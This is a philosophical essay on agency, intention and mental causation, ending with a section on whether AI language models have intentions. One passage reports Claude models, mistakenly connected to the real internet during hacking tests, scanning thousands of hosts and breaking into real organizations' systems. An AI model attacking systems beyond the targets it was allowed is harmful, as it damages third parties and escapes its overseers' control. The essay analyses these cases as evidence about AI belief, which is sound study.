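In their example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that a hidden object is in position 1 rather than position 2. Suppose the number is 0, which represents certainty that the object is in position 2. The machine takes action 1, after which, in the imagined world, the object is equally likely to be in either position. It then receives an input that has probability 1/5 if the object is in position 1 and 3/5 if it is in position 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of position 1 is now (1/5) / (1/5 + 3/5) = 1/4. The machine's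 number changes from 0 to 0.25, as the interpretation requires. If it changed to 0.3, the interpretation would fail.

The map ψ can assign the same belief to many internal states, so an interpretation may be a coarse-graining of the machine. Biehl and Virgo require only that the beliefs are consistent with one another and with what the machine does, so a machine can pass the test even if its beliefs about its surroundings are false.

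Any deterministic machine can pass this test. We can interpret it as acting in a world whose hidden state always matches the machine's own internal state, and which rewards whatever output the machine produces in that state. If we also interpret the machine as always knowing this hidden state, it updates its beliefs perfectly and always chooses the best action. The test therefore cannot be used to identify which machines are agents, but it can rule out a particular interpretation, such as a specific claim about how a robot keeps track of where its charger is.

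### Measuring intention without naming a goal

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, try to avoid choosing a goal at all. Drawing on neuroscience, they propose five measures of how a system's actions are related to its past actions and to events around it:

- Conflict is how uncertain the next action is, given current events. In symbols, it is the conditional entropy H(Aₜ₊₁ | Eₜ), and it should be relatively high.
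- Control is acting in spite of events that make the action less likely. For an action α and an event e, it requires log₂[p(α | e) / p(α)] to be negative.
- Memory is how much information past actions carry about the next one.
- Endogeny means that no single event says much about the next action, once we know the previous action.
- Complexity is how much events say about the action when taken together but not separately. For example, if two switches control a landing light, the position of one switch alone doesn't tell us whether the light is on.

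They regard intentional action as a matter of degree, and none of the five measures is sufficient by itself.

Suppose someone on her way to work keeps walking 95% of the time, but only 50% of the time when she sees a banknote on the ground. If she walks past a banknote, she scores log₂(0.5/0.95), or about −0.93 bits, on the measure of control, which counts as resisting a distraction. Oddly, someone so determined that she never stops for anything scores zero, because banknotes don't make her any less likely to keep walking.

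Pandžić and colleagues have not tested the measures on any system, but they predict how four kinds of artificial agent will score. They expect agents that plan with a model of the world to score highest on control, memory, endogeny and complexity, and agents with simple reflexes to score low on every measure. They also expect an agent that acts at random to score low on endogeny, but their own formula should give it a high score, since no event carries information about what it will do.

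The planning robot on the grid might fail the test. If we count its position as a single event, that event determines every move it makes, so it scores zero for conflict and poorly for endogeny. If we split its position and the layout of the walls into many smaller events, its scores for endogeny and complexity could improve without any change in the robot.

### Whether agency depends on a frame

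Each of these methods requires the observer to make some choices first, such as which goals to consider or what to count as an event. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, conclude that whether something is an agent depends on a level of abstraction, by which they mean a set of features that an observer has chosen to track. At a given level, an agent must respond to stimuli by changing state, be able to change state without a stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which it changes state. (In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, from the same year, they defend levels as a method of analysis.)

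A thermostat that learns when a family gets up can meet the third condition at one level of description and fail it at another. Its rules seem to change from week to week if we track only the time, the temperature and the heating, but if we also track the numbers in its memory, we see that it follows one fixed program.

Abel and colleagues make a similar argument about agency in general. They say that we have to make four choices before we can decide whether something is an agent, and they call a set of such choices a frame:

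1. A boundary between the system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or not.
2. A set of causal variables, which we need in order to say whether the system is the source of its own actions.
3. A principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones. Without one, we can fit any behaviour by supposing that every outcome is worth zero to the system.
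4. A decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs may or may not count.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They think agency could then not be an objective feature of anything.

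Having to choose a frame doesn't make a description subjective. A car has one speed relative to the road and another relative to a passing train, and both are objective. But physicists have exact rules for converting between the two, and Abel and colleagues have nothing similar. They have not defined frames mathematically, they describe the choices as arbitrary, and they leave open how to choose a good frame. If any frame were as good as any other, the objection would be hard to answer.

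But some frames lead to better predictions than others, and the observer doesn't get to choose which ones do. An observer can predict what the planning robot will do when someone builds a wall if the frame includes the charger among the possible goals, but not if the only goal it includes is moving right. The choice of frame also matters more for some systems than for others. Anna counts as an agent under all but very strange frames, while a small change in the frame can change whether a thermostat counts as one.

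The alternative that Kagan, Earp and colleagues propose is to look at how a system processes information. They distinguish three classes. Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states but transform their inputs according to a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the transformation Tₜ itself changes in response to the system's own output:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + noise, and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ),

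where I is the input and R is the output. They think an agent must belong to Class III, although not everything in Class III is an agent.

This still depends on a choice of frame. The rule G never changes, so we could count T as one of the system's internal states and say that the system follows a fixed rule, which would put it in Class II. Whether to call something a changing rule or a changing state is the same kind of choice as the fourth one Abel and colleagues describe.

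Thermostats are also hard to place in the classification. The paper puts on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, in Class II. Its simulated Class I thermostat follows a regular timetable and ignores the input, so it is more like a timer.

### A thermostat and a culture of neurons

An ordinary thermostat is deterministic, so by McGregor and colleagues' theorem some goal picks out its behaviour uniquely. That tells us very little, since the same is true of a broken one. Orseau and colleagues compare two short descriptions of it: "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "make sure the temperature is close to the setting". Neither is much simpler than the other, which is why they agree with Dennett that thermostats are a borderline case. (By contrast, they say that the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays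 the board game Go, is easy to describe by its goal of winning and very hard to describe mechanically.)

The two descriptions of the thermostat do make different predictions if an electrician connects its heating signal to an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the thermostat will turn on the air conditioner and leave it on, making the room even colder. Only the mechanical description predicts this. In this respect the thermostat is like the robot with a stored table.

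Living neurons are harder to classify. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew about 800,000 mouse brain cells or a million human brain cells on each of several electrode-covered chips, which they connected to a simulation of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on the ball's position, and activity in other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down. The cells received a brief, predictable stimulus when the paddle hit the ball. When it missed, they received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

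The researchers analysed 399 sessions, 239 of them with cultures that played with full information. The rest were controls, in which the chip had no cells, random noise moved the paddle, or living cells moved it without receiving information about the ball. The researchers compared the first five minutes of each session with the last fifteen. Only the mouse and human cultures had longer rallies in the later period, when they also outperformed all the controls. The human cultures had started out worse than the empty chips. More movement did not explain the improvement, because the paddle moved most in the sessions with random noise, and this did not improve performance.

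A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. In one condition, the cultures received predictable stimulation for hits and unpredictable stimulation for misses, as before. In another, a miss was followed by a pause without stimulation before the ball restarted. In a third, the ball bounced and carried on after a miss, and the cells still received information about its position. Only the cultures in the first condition improved significantly over time. The cultures did not robustly retain their learning from one day to the next, and seemed to relearn the game in each session.

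Many neuroscientists disliked how Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues described these results. Thirty of them wrote of a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community" in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). One expert told the Science Media Centre that the cultures showed simple circuit responses, not the intelligence of science fiction. Part of the dispute is about the word "sentience", which the original paper defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Most people mean much more by it. The evidence of learning within a session doesn't depend on that definition.

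Whether the neurons had the goal of hitting the ball is a separate question. The ball and paddle existed only in the researchers' software, which could have displayed the same signals as a different game. The researchers call the goal "externally defined". They explain the improvement by the theory that neurons act to make their input more predictable. On this theory, hitting the ball was only a means to avoid unpredictable stimulation. The cultures that received no feedback support this explanation, since they could detect the ball but did not get better at hitting it. The researchers also mention a more mechanical possibility, that predictable stimulation stabilizes the connections between neurons and unpredictable stimulation disrupts them.

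None of the three feedback conditions reversed the stimuli by following hits with unpredictable stimulation and misses with predictable stimulation. With the stimuli reversed, cultures that had the goal of hitting the ball should still learn to hit it, while cultures that act to avoid unpredictable input should learn to miss. But the mechanical explanation also predicts that they would learn to miss, so this experiment could not show that the cultures had any goal. Better evidence would be a culture that had learned to use the paddle and then, when the paddle stopped working, quickly switched to another way of keeping its input predictable.

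## Whether intentions cause anything

Anna could intend to catch the six o'clock train, and the planning robot could have the goal of reaching its charger, even if the intention and the goal have no effects. Perhaps neurons move Anna's legs, circuits turn the robot's wheels, and nothing else contributes. Epiphenomenalism is the view that mental states have no effects. Samuel Alexander, who believed in emergence, complained that it supposes something to exist "which has nothing to do, no purpose to serve".

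Critics of Davidson's anomalous monism thought it led to epiphenomenalism. Jaegwon Kim argued that the same problem arises for anyone who thinks intentions supervene on physical states without being identical to them.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Call Anna's intention M, the exact neural state that realizes it N, and her walking to the station B. The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* discusses in several versions, has three premises:

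1. M supervenes on N, but M and N are different properties.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Physical effects do not regularly have two sufficient causes at once.

Anna's walking is a physical effect, so by the second premise it has a sufficient physical cause, and N is the obvious candidate. If M also caused it, it would have two causes, each sufficient on its own. This can happen, as when a firing squad kills someone with two bullets that would each have been fatal, but it would be a very strange coincidence if it happened whenever anyone acted. So M does not cause Anna to walk.

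Kim rules out a causal chain from N to M to the walking, because N realizes M rather than causing it, and the two are present at the same moment. He sees a similar problem with M causing other mental states, such as a worry about the ticket. Kim thinks that to bring about a higher-level property, one has to bring about the conditions it depends on, as a sculptor makes a block of marble beautiful by giving it the right shape and texture. M could therefore cause the worry only by causing the neural state that realizes the worry, and N is already sufficient for that neural state.

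Some philosophers reject the second premise. Lynne Rudder Baker argues that if it conflicts with our ordinary and scientific explanations, many of which cite mental states, we should give up the premise rather than the explanations. The third premise is easier to question. Either bullet could have hit without the other, but N cannot occur without M, so it is no coincidence that both are present whenever Anna acts. This doesn't explain what M contributes to her action.

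The argument also applies to geology, biology and any other science whose properties can be physically realized in many ways. Ned Block pointed out that if lower-level causes always exclude higher-level ones, and there is no lowest level, then nothing causes anything. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument must be wrong. Others reply that we still need to know how higher-level properties can have effects.

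Kim's own solution is to deny the first premise where he can. If M reduces to N, there is only one property, and M has all of N's effects. Reduction in his sense requires a functional definition and a realizer, so intentions may well qualify, and the argument is then mainly a problem for consciousness. But the man asleep on the bench is in a very different neural state from Anna, so his intention to catch the train must be a different property from hers, although the same concept covers both. Anyone who wants to say that the same kind of intention brought both of them to the station needs another reply to the argument.

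### The state that makes the difference

List and Menzies reply in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* that something can be sufficient for an effect without causing it. They imagine a drug that cures patients who take at least 150 mg. One patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference to the recovery. Taking exactly 150 mg was sufficient but did not make the difference, because the patient would also have recovered on 200 mg. Taking more than 50 mg did not make the difference either, because 100 mg would have been too little.

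On their account, F causes G if two counterfactuals are true: if F were present, G would be present, and if F were absent, G would be absent. The first excludes causes that are not specific enough, and the second excludes causes that are too specific.

List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. If he did not intend to vote "yes", he would not raise his arm. If he had that intention in similar circumstances, he would raise it. Both counterfactuals are true, so List counts the intention as a cause. Only the second holds for the exact neural state that realized the intention. Whenever he is in that state, his arm goes up. But if he had not been in exactly that state, he would probably have been in a slightly different one that realized the same intention, and his arm would still have gone up.

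List also makes this point using control variables, quantities whose changes lead to systematic changes in something else. He quotes John Campbell, who claims that psychological states supervene on physical states and are control variables for human actions, but that there are no control variables for those actions at the physical level. For example, giving List a reason is usually a better way to change his vote than interfering with his neurons.

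In some cases, the exact neural state is a cause too. Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, imagines someone who intends to dial a number and does so with a shaking hand. A slightly different neural state would have realized the same intention and led to the same dialling, but without the shaking. By List and Menzies's test, both the intention and the exact neural state cause the shaking, but only the intention causes the dialling. The intention therefore excludes the neural state as a cause of the dialling, which reverses Kim's conclusion.

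Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, object that dialling is a physical event that now seems to have no physical cause. They think Menzies must accept this, weaken the second premise to require only sufficient physical conditions, or say that actions usually do depend on the exact neural state. They find all three answers unsatisfactory. Menzies accepted that physical effects need not have physical causes of the difference-making kind. Weslake thinks this goes too far, because whatever is causally sufficient for an effect is surely one of its causes. On this view, the intention explains the dialling better, but the neural state also causes it.

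The objection is weaker than it might seem, because List and Menzies agree that the neural state is sufficient for the action, and the evidence from physics concerns sufficiency. It doesn't show that the most detailed conditions make the difference. Kim could reply that by "cause" he means whatever produces the effect, not whatever makes a difference to it. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained production clearly. If production only means reliable sufficiency, then taking contraceptive pills produces a man's failure to become pregnant. This is a fair challenge, though someone might meet it by describing the physical process that runs from brain to arm.

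One of List and Menzies's examples raises a harder problem. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes monkeys' plans to reach for things. A program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average firing rates, so List and Menzies conclude that the exact sequence is too specific to be the cause of the reaching. But an average firing rate is also a neural property. If a monkey would reach for a target when, and only when, certain neurons had the right average rates, those rates would pass both tests, and Campbell's third claim would be false for monkeys.

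In List and Menzies's theory, the intention and the average rates can both be causes in such a case. So their reply protects the intention from exclusion by an exact neural state, but it doesn't show that only psychological descriptions have the right amount of detail. The intention has a clearer advantage when we compare people whose brains are doing different things, such as Anna and the man on the bench.

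### Some of the realizer's powers

Jessica Wilson accepts that higher-level features depend on lower-level ones and looks at what each can do. By a power, she means only the contribution that a feature makes to what a thing can bring about in given circumstances. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic, and falls when dropped because it has mass. She calls a feature weakly emergent if it has some, but not all, of the powers of the lower-level feature it depends on. (This is a different sense from Bedau's, and has nothing to do with simulation.)

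For example, Anna's exact neural state has the power to send her towards the station and the power to produce a particular trace on a recording of her brain's electrical activity. Her intention has only the first power, because she could have had the same intention with a different trace. The intention and the neural state are therefore different features. They do not compete to make Anna walk, because the intention's power to make her walk is one of the neural state's powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with Gus stepping on Lilian's toe. Gus and his foot both hurt her, but we don't treat them as rival causes.

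Critics of this approach, including Kim and Heil, can point out that the neural state already has every power the intention has, so an inventory that listed only the neural state would not leave out any power. We could also call any other subset of those powers a feature, and most would be as worthless as a level of description made by dropping a decimal place. Wilson can answer that special sciences such as psychology have laws of their own about some of these subsets. That is a good reason to single out the powers that belong to intentions, but a critic could accept it and still say that the neural state does all the causing.

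*Nonreductive physicalism or emergent dualism* objects more broadly that nobody can consistently hold both that mental properties are distinct from the physical properties that realize them and that properties are to be understood through their causal powers. Wilson tries to avoid committing herself to any such theory of properties. She thinks even someone who believes that causation is nothing more than regularity can accept her notion of a power.

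Intentions also raise a difficulty of their own, because we can't identify an intention's powers by studying its realizer alone. Anna's neural state makes her walk, while the sleeping man's state leaves him on the bench until his alarm rings. The two states share a conditional power, perhaps the power to lead someone to the train when they believe it is time to go. To find that power among the powers of a neural state, we would have to know which other neural states realize the belief. Wilson's account can allow for this.

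### Causes made of smaller causes

Bedau uses a glider gun to defend downward causation, in which something large affects something small. His gun fires a glider every 46 steps. A cell in the gliders' path comes alive when a glider touches it, stays alive for three more steps, and is then dead for 42 until the next glider arrives. The gun causes this pattern in a single cell, which Bedau thinks is no more mysterious than a wave knocking down a sandcastle and throwing one grain of sand into the air.

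The gun's effect on cell 17 is the combined effect of the gun's cells, step by step, so it breaks no rule and does not compete with theirs. It is not circular either, because the gun affects cell 17 later and does not alter the cells that make up the gun at that moment. Kim agrees that the timing matters. He doubts that a whole can cause its parts to have, at one moment, the features the whole depends on at that moment, but he sees no mystery in an earlier state of a whole affecting its parts later. For example, when he walks to the kitchen for a drink of water, all his organs end up there.

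Kim would still ask why the later effect is due to the higher-level state and not just to its realizer. Bedau answers that the two are not separate things. This seems to give up the first premise of the exclusion argument. If so, the gun avoids exclusion only because it is nothing more than its cells.

Bedau wants more than that. He compares the gun with a messy arrangement of cells that happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders. In both cases, the histories of the individual cells explain the six gliders. But if something had destroyed the gun's first six gliders, it would have produced six more just like them, as would many other arrangements that form the same kind of gun. Nothing similar is true of the messy arrangement. A transit strike can likewise make everyone late for work by causing a traffic jam, and they would have been late even if different cars had been on the road.

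These comparisons show that "it is a glider gun" is informative. But they concern a kind that includes many arrangements of cells, whereas Bedau identifies a gun with one particular arrangement. We can still ask whether those cells emit gliders because they form a gun or because of exactly which cells are alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar worry about theories that identify each instance of a mental property with an instance of a physical one. The natural answer, which List and Menzies give, is that being a gun makes the difference. On Bedau's account, downward causation no longer seems paradoxical, but he needs something like their account to explain why the higher-level kind matters.

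### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel tried to measure whether a higher-level description captures more causation than a lower-level one. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) describes his measure, effective information, as a form of mutual information between successive states, based on interventions. Someone sets the system to a state chosen at random and lets it run for one step. Effective information is how much the resulting state reveals, on average, about the starting state.

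Take a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves at random to state 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/3. From state 4, it always stays in state 4. Suppose an experimenter sets it to each of the four states with probability 1/4. The chance that it is in state 1 after one step is then 3 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and the same is true of states 2 and 3. The chance of state 4 is also 1/4. Each starting state changes these chances:

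- Starting in state 1, 2 or 3 raises the probability of each possible result from 1/4 to 1/3, which is worth log₂[(1/3) / (1/4)] ≈ 0.415 bits.
- Starting in state 4 raises the probability of ending in state 4 from 1/4 to 1, which is worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 ≈ 0.81 bits.

States 1, 2 and 3 can be grouped as A, with state 4 as B. Each of these two states always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets the system to A or B with probability 1/2 each, the result is also A or B with probability 1/2 each. Either starting state raises the probability of its result from 1/2 to 1, which gives 1 bit of information, so the average is 1 bit.

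The coarser description scores 0.19 bits more, a gain that Hoel calls causal emergence. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), he explains such gains as a trade between size and effectiveness. Grouping the four states into two lowers the maximum from 2 bits to 1, but raises the share of that maximum the system achieves from about 41% to 100%.

The trouble is that the experimenter did different things in the two cases. As *When the map is better than the territory* explains, an intervention on a group is an average over interventions on its members. Setting the system to A half the time therefore means setting it to states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/6 each, and to state 4 with probability 1/2. With those probabilities, starting in state 1 raises the chance of each possible result from 1/6 to 1/3, which is worth 1 bit, and starting in state 4 is also worth 1 bit. The detailed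 description then scores as well as the coarse one:

| Probability of setting states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the figure for four states in the first row with the figure for two groups in the second. When the interventions are the same, grouping does not increase the figure.

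The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a related criticism. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) concedes that overall effective information does not increase when calculated using the states' actual probabilities, but replies that it still increases for some individual transitions and that other measures of causation increase too. In the four-state system, however, grouping states does not increase the effective information of any transition if both descriptions use the same probabilities.

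*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports that the philosopher Joe Dewhurst doubted that Hoel's measure was about causal powers and thought the theory was about explanation. The survey adds that there is no empirical reason to prefer equal probabilities to any others.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) accepts that the original theory needed equal probabilities to detect emergence, and that this was a serious fault. The new version is based on "causal primitives", roughly how reliably a cause leads to its effect and how much the effect depends on that cause. It still recommends equal probabilities, but also finds gains with other choices, including the observed probabilities at both levels.

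The four-state system shows why such gains are possible. State 1 leads to state 1 only a third of the time, while A always leads to A, whatever the experimenter does. But these are different effects, and state 1 always leads to A as well. If we take ending in A as the effect in both cases, A's advantage is that the effect depends on it. If the system had not been in state 1, it might have been in state 2 and still ended in A. If it had not been in A, it would not have ended in A. This is a numerical example of List and Menzies's second counterfactual.

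The dispute has since moved to what else a good coarse description must do. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats Hoel's measure as a special case of a wider theory. In that theory, a rise in effective information counts as emergence only if a suitable mapping turns the detailed dynamics into the coarse dynamics. The paper notes that later work also requires the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy. Group A would do poorly on this requirement because it leaves three detailed states equally likely.

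### From causes in general to Anna's intention

Suppose Anna intends to catch a train and does. According to List and Menzies, her intention caused her to be on the train if she would not have been on it without that intention. But suppose a friend was waiting on the platform to pull her aboard if she hesitated. She would then have been on the train even without the intention, although she in fact got on because of it. List and Menzies set aside cases with a backup cause. They could say that her intention made a difference to whether she stepped aboard by herself. Their account supports the claim that intentions cause actions in ordinary cases, but it is not a complete theory of when an intention has caused something.

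Wilson's account gives a simpler answer about the friend, because Anna's intention can exercise a power even when something else could have caused her to board. But it requires that everyone who intends to catch a train shares a set of powers that deserves to count as a feature. Bedau's reply establishes less. It lets us say that a particular event in Anna was both an intention and a neural event, and that it caused her to board, but it doesn't tell us whether the event did so because it was an intention.

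Hoel's measure compares whole descriptions of a system, so it would not single out this intention. Using it also requires knowing the detailed dynamics and the right grouping, and *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* notes that researchers rarely know both. Even if somebody found a grouping of Anna's brain states with a very high score, they would need other evidence that the groups were intentions.

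None of these replies applies only to minds. Whether a Roomba docks depends on its charge being low, but usually not on the exact number of milliamp-hours left. So showing that a higher-level state has effects does not show that it is an intention.

Functional definitions may also make it trivial that intentions cause actions. If an intention to catch a train is by definition whatever leads someone to try to catch it, then "she tried because she intended to" seems to mean only that whatever made her try made her try. Davidson replied to Melden that only the descriptions of the intention and the action are logically connected. That reply helps less here because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it requires some other way to describe the cause, and functionalists think there is nothing more to the state than its causes and effects.

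The worry is less serious for intentions, because their definition involves many effects that also depend on what the person believes. Anna's intention to catch the train explains why she turned down a drink at half past five, why she is now hurrying, and why she would run if she learned that her watch was slow. We could infer her intention from the first two and use it to predict the third, which we could not do if "she intends to catch the train" meant only that something was making her hurry.

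## Attributing intentions to AI systems

Anna's intention to catch the train explains several things she does. Many people deny that a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could have intentions that explain its behavior. They think such a program only does arithmetic to predict text, so it can't intend anything.

They are right about the arithmetic. A language model takes in text, divided into short pieces called tokens, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The computer combines numbers that represent the text with billions of stored numbers, the weights, which developers set by training the model on a huge amount of writing. This gives each token a score, z, and the computer turns the scores into probabilities:

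P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose "The train leaves at" had only three possible continuations, with scores of 2 for "six", 1 for "noon" and −3 for "banana". Their probabilities would be about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and calculates again. If developers have connected the model to a web browser, some of the tokens are commands to open a page or submit a form.

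### Whether arithmetic rules out intentions

A complete description of this process mentions only arithmetic. To conclude that the model intends nothing, we must also assume that a system lacks any property its complete low-level description leaves out. But a complete description of Anna's neurons leaves out intentions too, so the same assumption implies that she doesn't intend to catch the train. It also implies that no computer has ever run a word processor. List makes this argument about AI systems, and adds that software engineers need the higher level of description.

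A weaker and much more plausible premise is that a system lacks any property that the low-level facts about it and its surroundings don't determine. But an argument from this premise must show that the arithmetic, together with whatever the model is connected to, doesn't determine that the model intends something, and a list of the operations doesn't show this.

Other people point out that human beings have bodies and feelings. If intentions require a body or feelings, a language model may well have no intentions. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't depend on the model's use of arithmetic and would apply equally to a machine made of gears.

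None of this shows that any model has intentions. A complete low-level description of a pocket calculator also leaves out intentions, and a calculator has none. Such descriptions omit intentions whether or not the system has them, so the omission is not evidence either way.

Training a model to predict text adjusts its weights so that its predictions improve. This explains how the model came to have its internal states, but not what those states do. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whom List quotes, argue that beliefs "might very well be helpful for making good predictions about tokens". For example, someone predicting the next move in the record of a chess game will do better by keeping track of the pieces. Developers also train models for goals other than prediction. Ward and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 further so that people would rate its answers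 as helpful and harmless.

### Belief, choice and control

According to List, an AI system would need to meet three requirements to have free will. It must be able to pursue goals based on states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose between, and those states must make the difference to what it does. Intention is most closely related to the first and third requirements, but List thinks that explaining what an agent does by its goals already assumes that it could have done something else.

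This seems to exclude deterministic programs. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. For example, many exact texts fit the macrostate "a user has asked for a breakfast idea", and a model might answer some with porridge and others with toast. Both answers are therefore possible at that level, even if each exact text allows only one.

The reply is correct, but even a die has alternatives in this sense. If we know only that somebody has thrown it, any of six results is possible, yet the die doesn't choose one. List excludes the die because describing it as an agent doesn't help to explain how it lands.

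List also declines to attribute choices to a simple chess computer. We can describe it as choosing the best move, but we can equally describe it as a device that goes from each position to one fixed next position. He thinks we should attribute choices only where that gives a clearly better explanation. His verdict on the chess computer is open to doubt, because in many cases the only short way to state the device's rule is to mention the goal. List concedes in a footnote that a description that must mention the goal may still include the choice.

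The difficult condition for language models is having beliefs and desires at all. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they put together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Levinstein and Herrmann treat this as a largely empirical question. A system that plays board games or plans a route from Prague to Toronto would benefit from an accurate internal map of the world, so researchers should look for one. List cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates. The encoding held up under varied prompts and was the same for different kinds of things, such as cities and landmarks.

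Such a map isn't yet a belief, because a belief also has to guide what its owner does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some evidence about this. It describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In an earlier account, Anthropic wrote that Claude had acted under a "false belief".

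If Claude believed the false sentence in its prompt, rather than merely having received it, good evidence against it should have changed what Claude did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one model could not reach its fictional target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into a company's application. At another point in the test, the same model found itself in a cloud account with "no connection to the capture-the-flag challenge", as the hacking exercise was called, and stopped its attack. We would expect this if the model had believed that its targets were part of the exercise. But this is only one run, and the company's application that the model broke into was also real.

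If the models did believe that the target was part of an exercise, they may have intended to attack it without intending to attack a real company, as Oedipus struck a man without intending to strike his own father.

### Acting when the outcome is already assured

Ward and colleagues define intention in a way that observers can test without looking inside the system. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action at least as good for the agent.

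In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurer will pay £20,000, the garage is worth £12,000 to Bob, and he doesn't care about the car. The definition tells us to compare his options after guaranteeing each outcome without a fire:

| | Value to Bob of burning | Value to Bob of not burning |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | £8,000 | £0 |
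| The insurer pays even without a fire | £8,000 | £20,000 |
| Alice's car is destroyed even without a fire | £8,000 | £0 |

Bob wouldn't burn the garage if he could get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still burn the garage if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he knows that he will.

Sometimes no single outcome explains an action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and she would keep her money if she could get only one of these benefits by giving. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another action as good.

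Ward and colleagues apply the definition to a program that other researchers had trained on the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers later put the coin in front of the program, so that it would collect the coin whatever it did next, the program still ran to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not its reason for running there, or at least not a sufficient one. Another version, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so by the definition it had intended to get the coin.

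They then tried the test on GPT-4, instructing it to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already included "banana", it just agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the user suggested an apple instead, it kept hinting at a banana. This control shows that GPT-4 was not simply reacting to the mention of any fruit.

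The definition worked less well in another example, in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed to already know how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused to translate the instructions. A naive use of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have identified the explosive until the user named it, or that naming it led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm.

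Either way, the extra sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. A researcher could separate the two by naming the explosive without saying what the user knows. If GPT-4 also refuses that prompt, its first answer is not evidence of an intention to teach anyone.

This problem will often arise with language models, because the usual way to tell a model that an outcome is assured is to change its prompt, and the new words can have other effects. The definition also assumes that the agent adapts reliably to changes in its situation and understands the situation as the observers do. Ward and colleagues accept that it is unclear how far language models meet these assumptions. Their conversations with GPT-4 are demonstrations and don't measure how often it behaves in these ways.

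### Shifting answers, imitation and meaning

If small changes in wording alter what a model does, it may not have a settled aim. Bratman thought that intentions resist reconsideration. Suppose a travel assistant built on a language model proposes a taxi, then proposes a bus when the user rewords the question slightly. It probably had no plan involving the taxi. But an assistant that switches to the bus after learning that the taxi costs £90 is behaving as a planner should. So whether a model has an intention depends partly on which kinds of change alter its answer. A new instruction is usually a relevant change, so a model that tries to elicit "banana" only in the conversation where it was instructed to is not being inconsistent.

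An AI system's errors can also provide evidence about its intentions. *The Hot Mess of AI*, an Anthropic paper from early 2026, examines whether AI systems fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by taking actions that serve no goal. If the travel assistant books the wrong hotel in 20 of 100 attempts, and all 20 hotels belong to the same chain, it may be favouring that chain, but if they have nothing in common, there is no reason to attribute an aim to the assistant.

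Another doubt is that a language model imitates people, who do have intentions, so its words will sound intentional whether or not it has intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to distrust our impressions here. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched moving triangles and circles and described pursuit, conflict and escape. Users of ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, credited it with understanding and empathy. Grammar may encourage such attributions, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes ChatGPT the subject of a verb that normally applies to a speaker.

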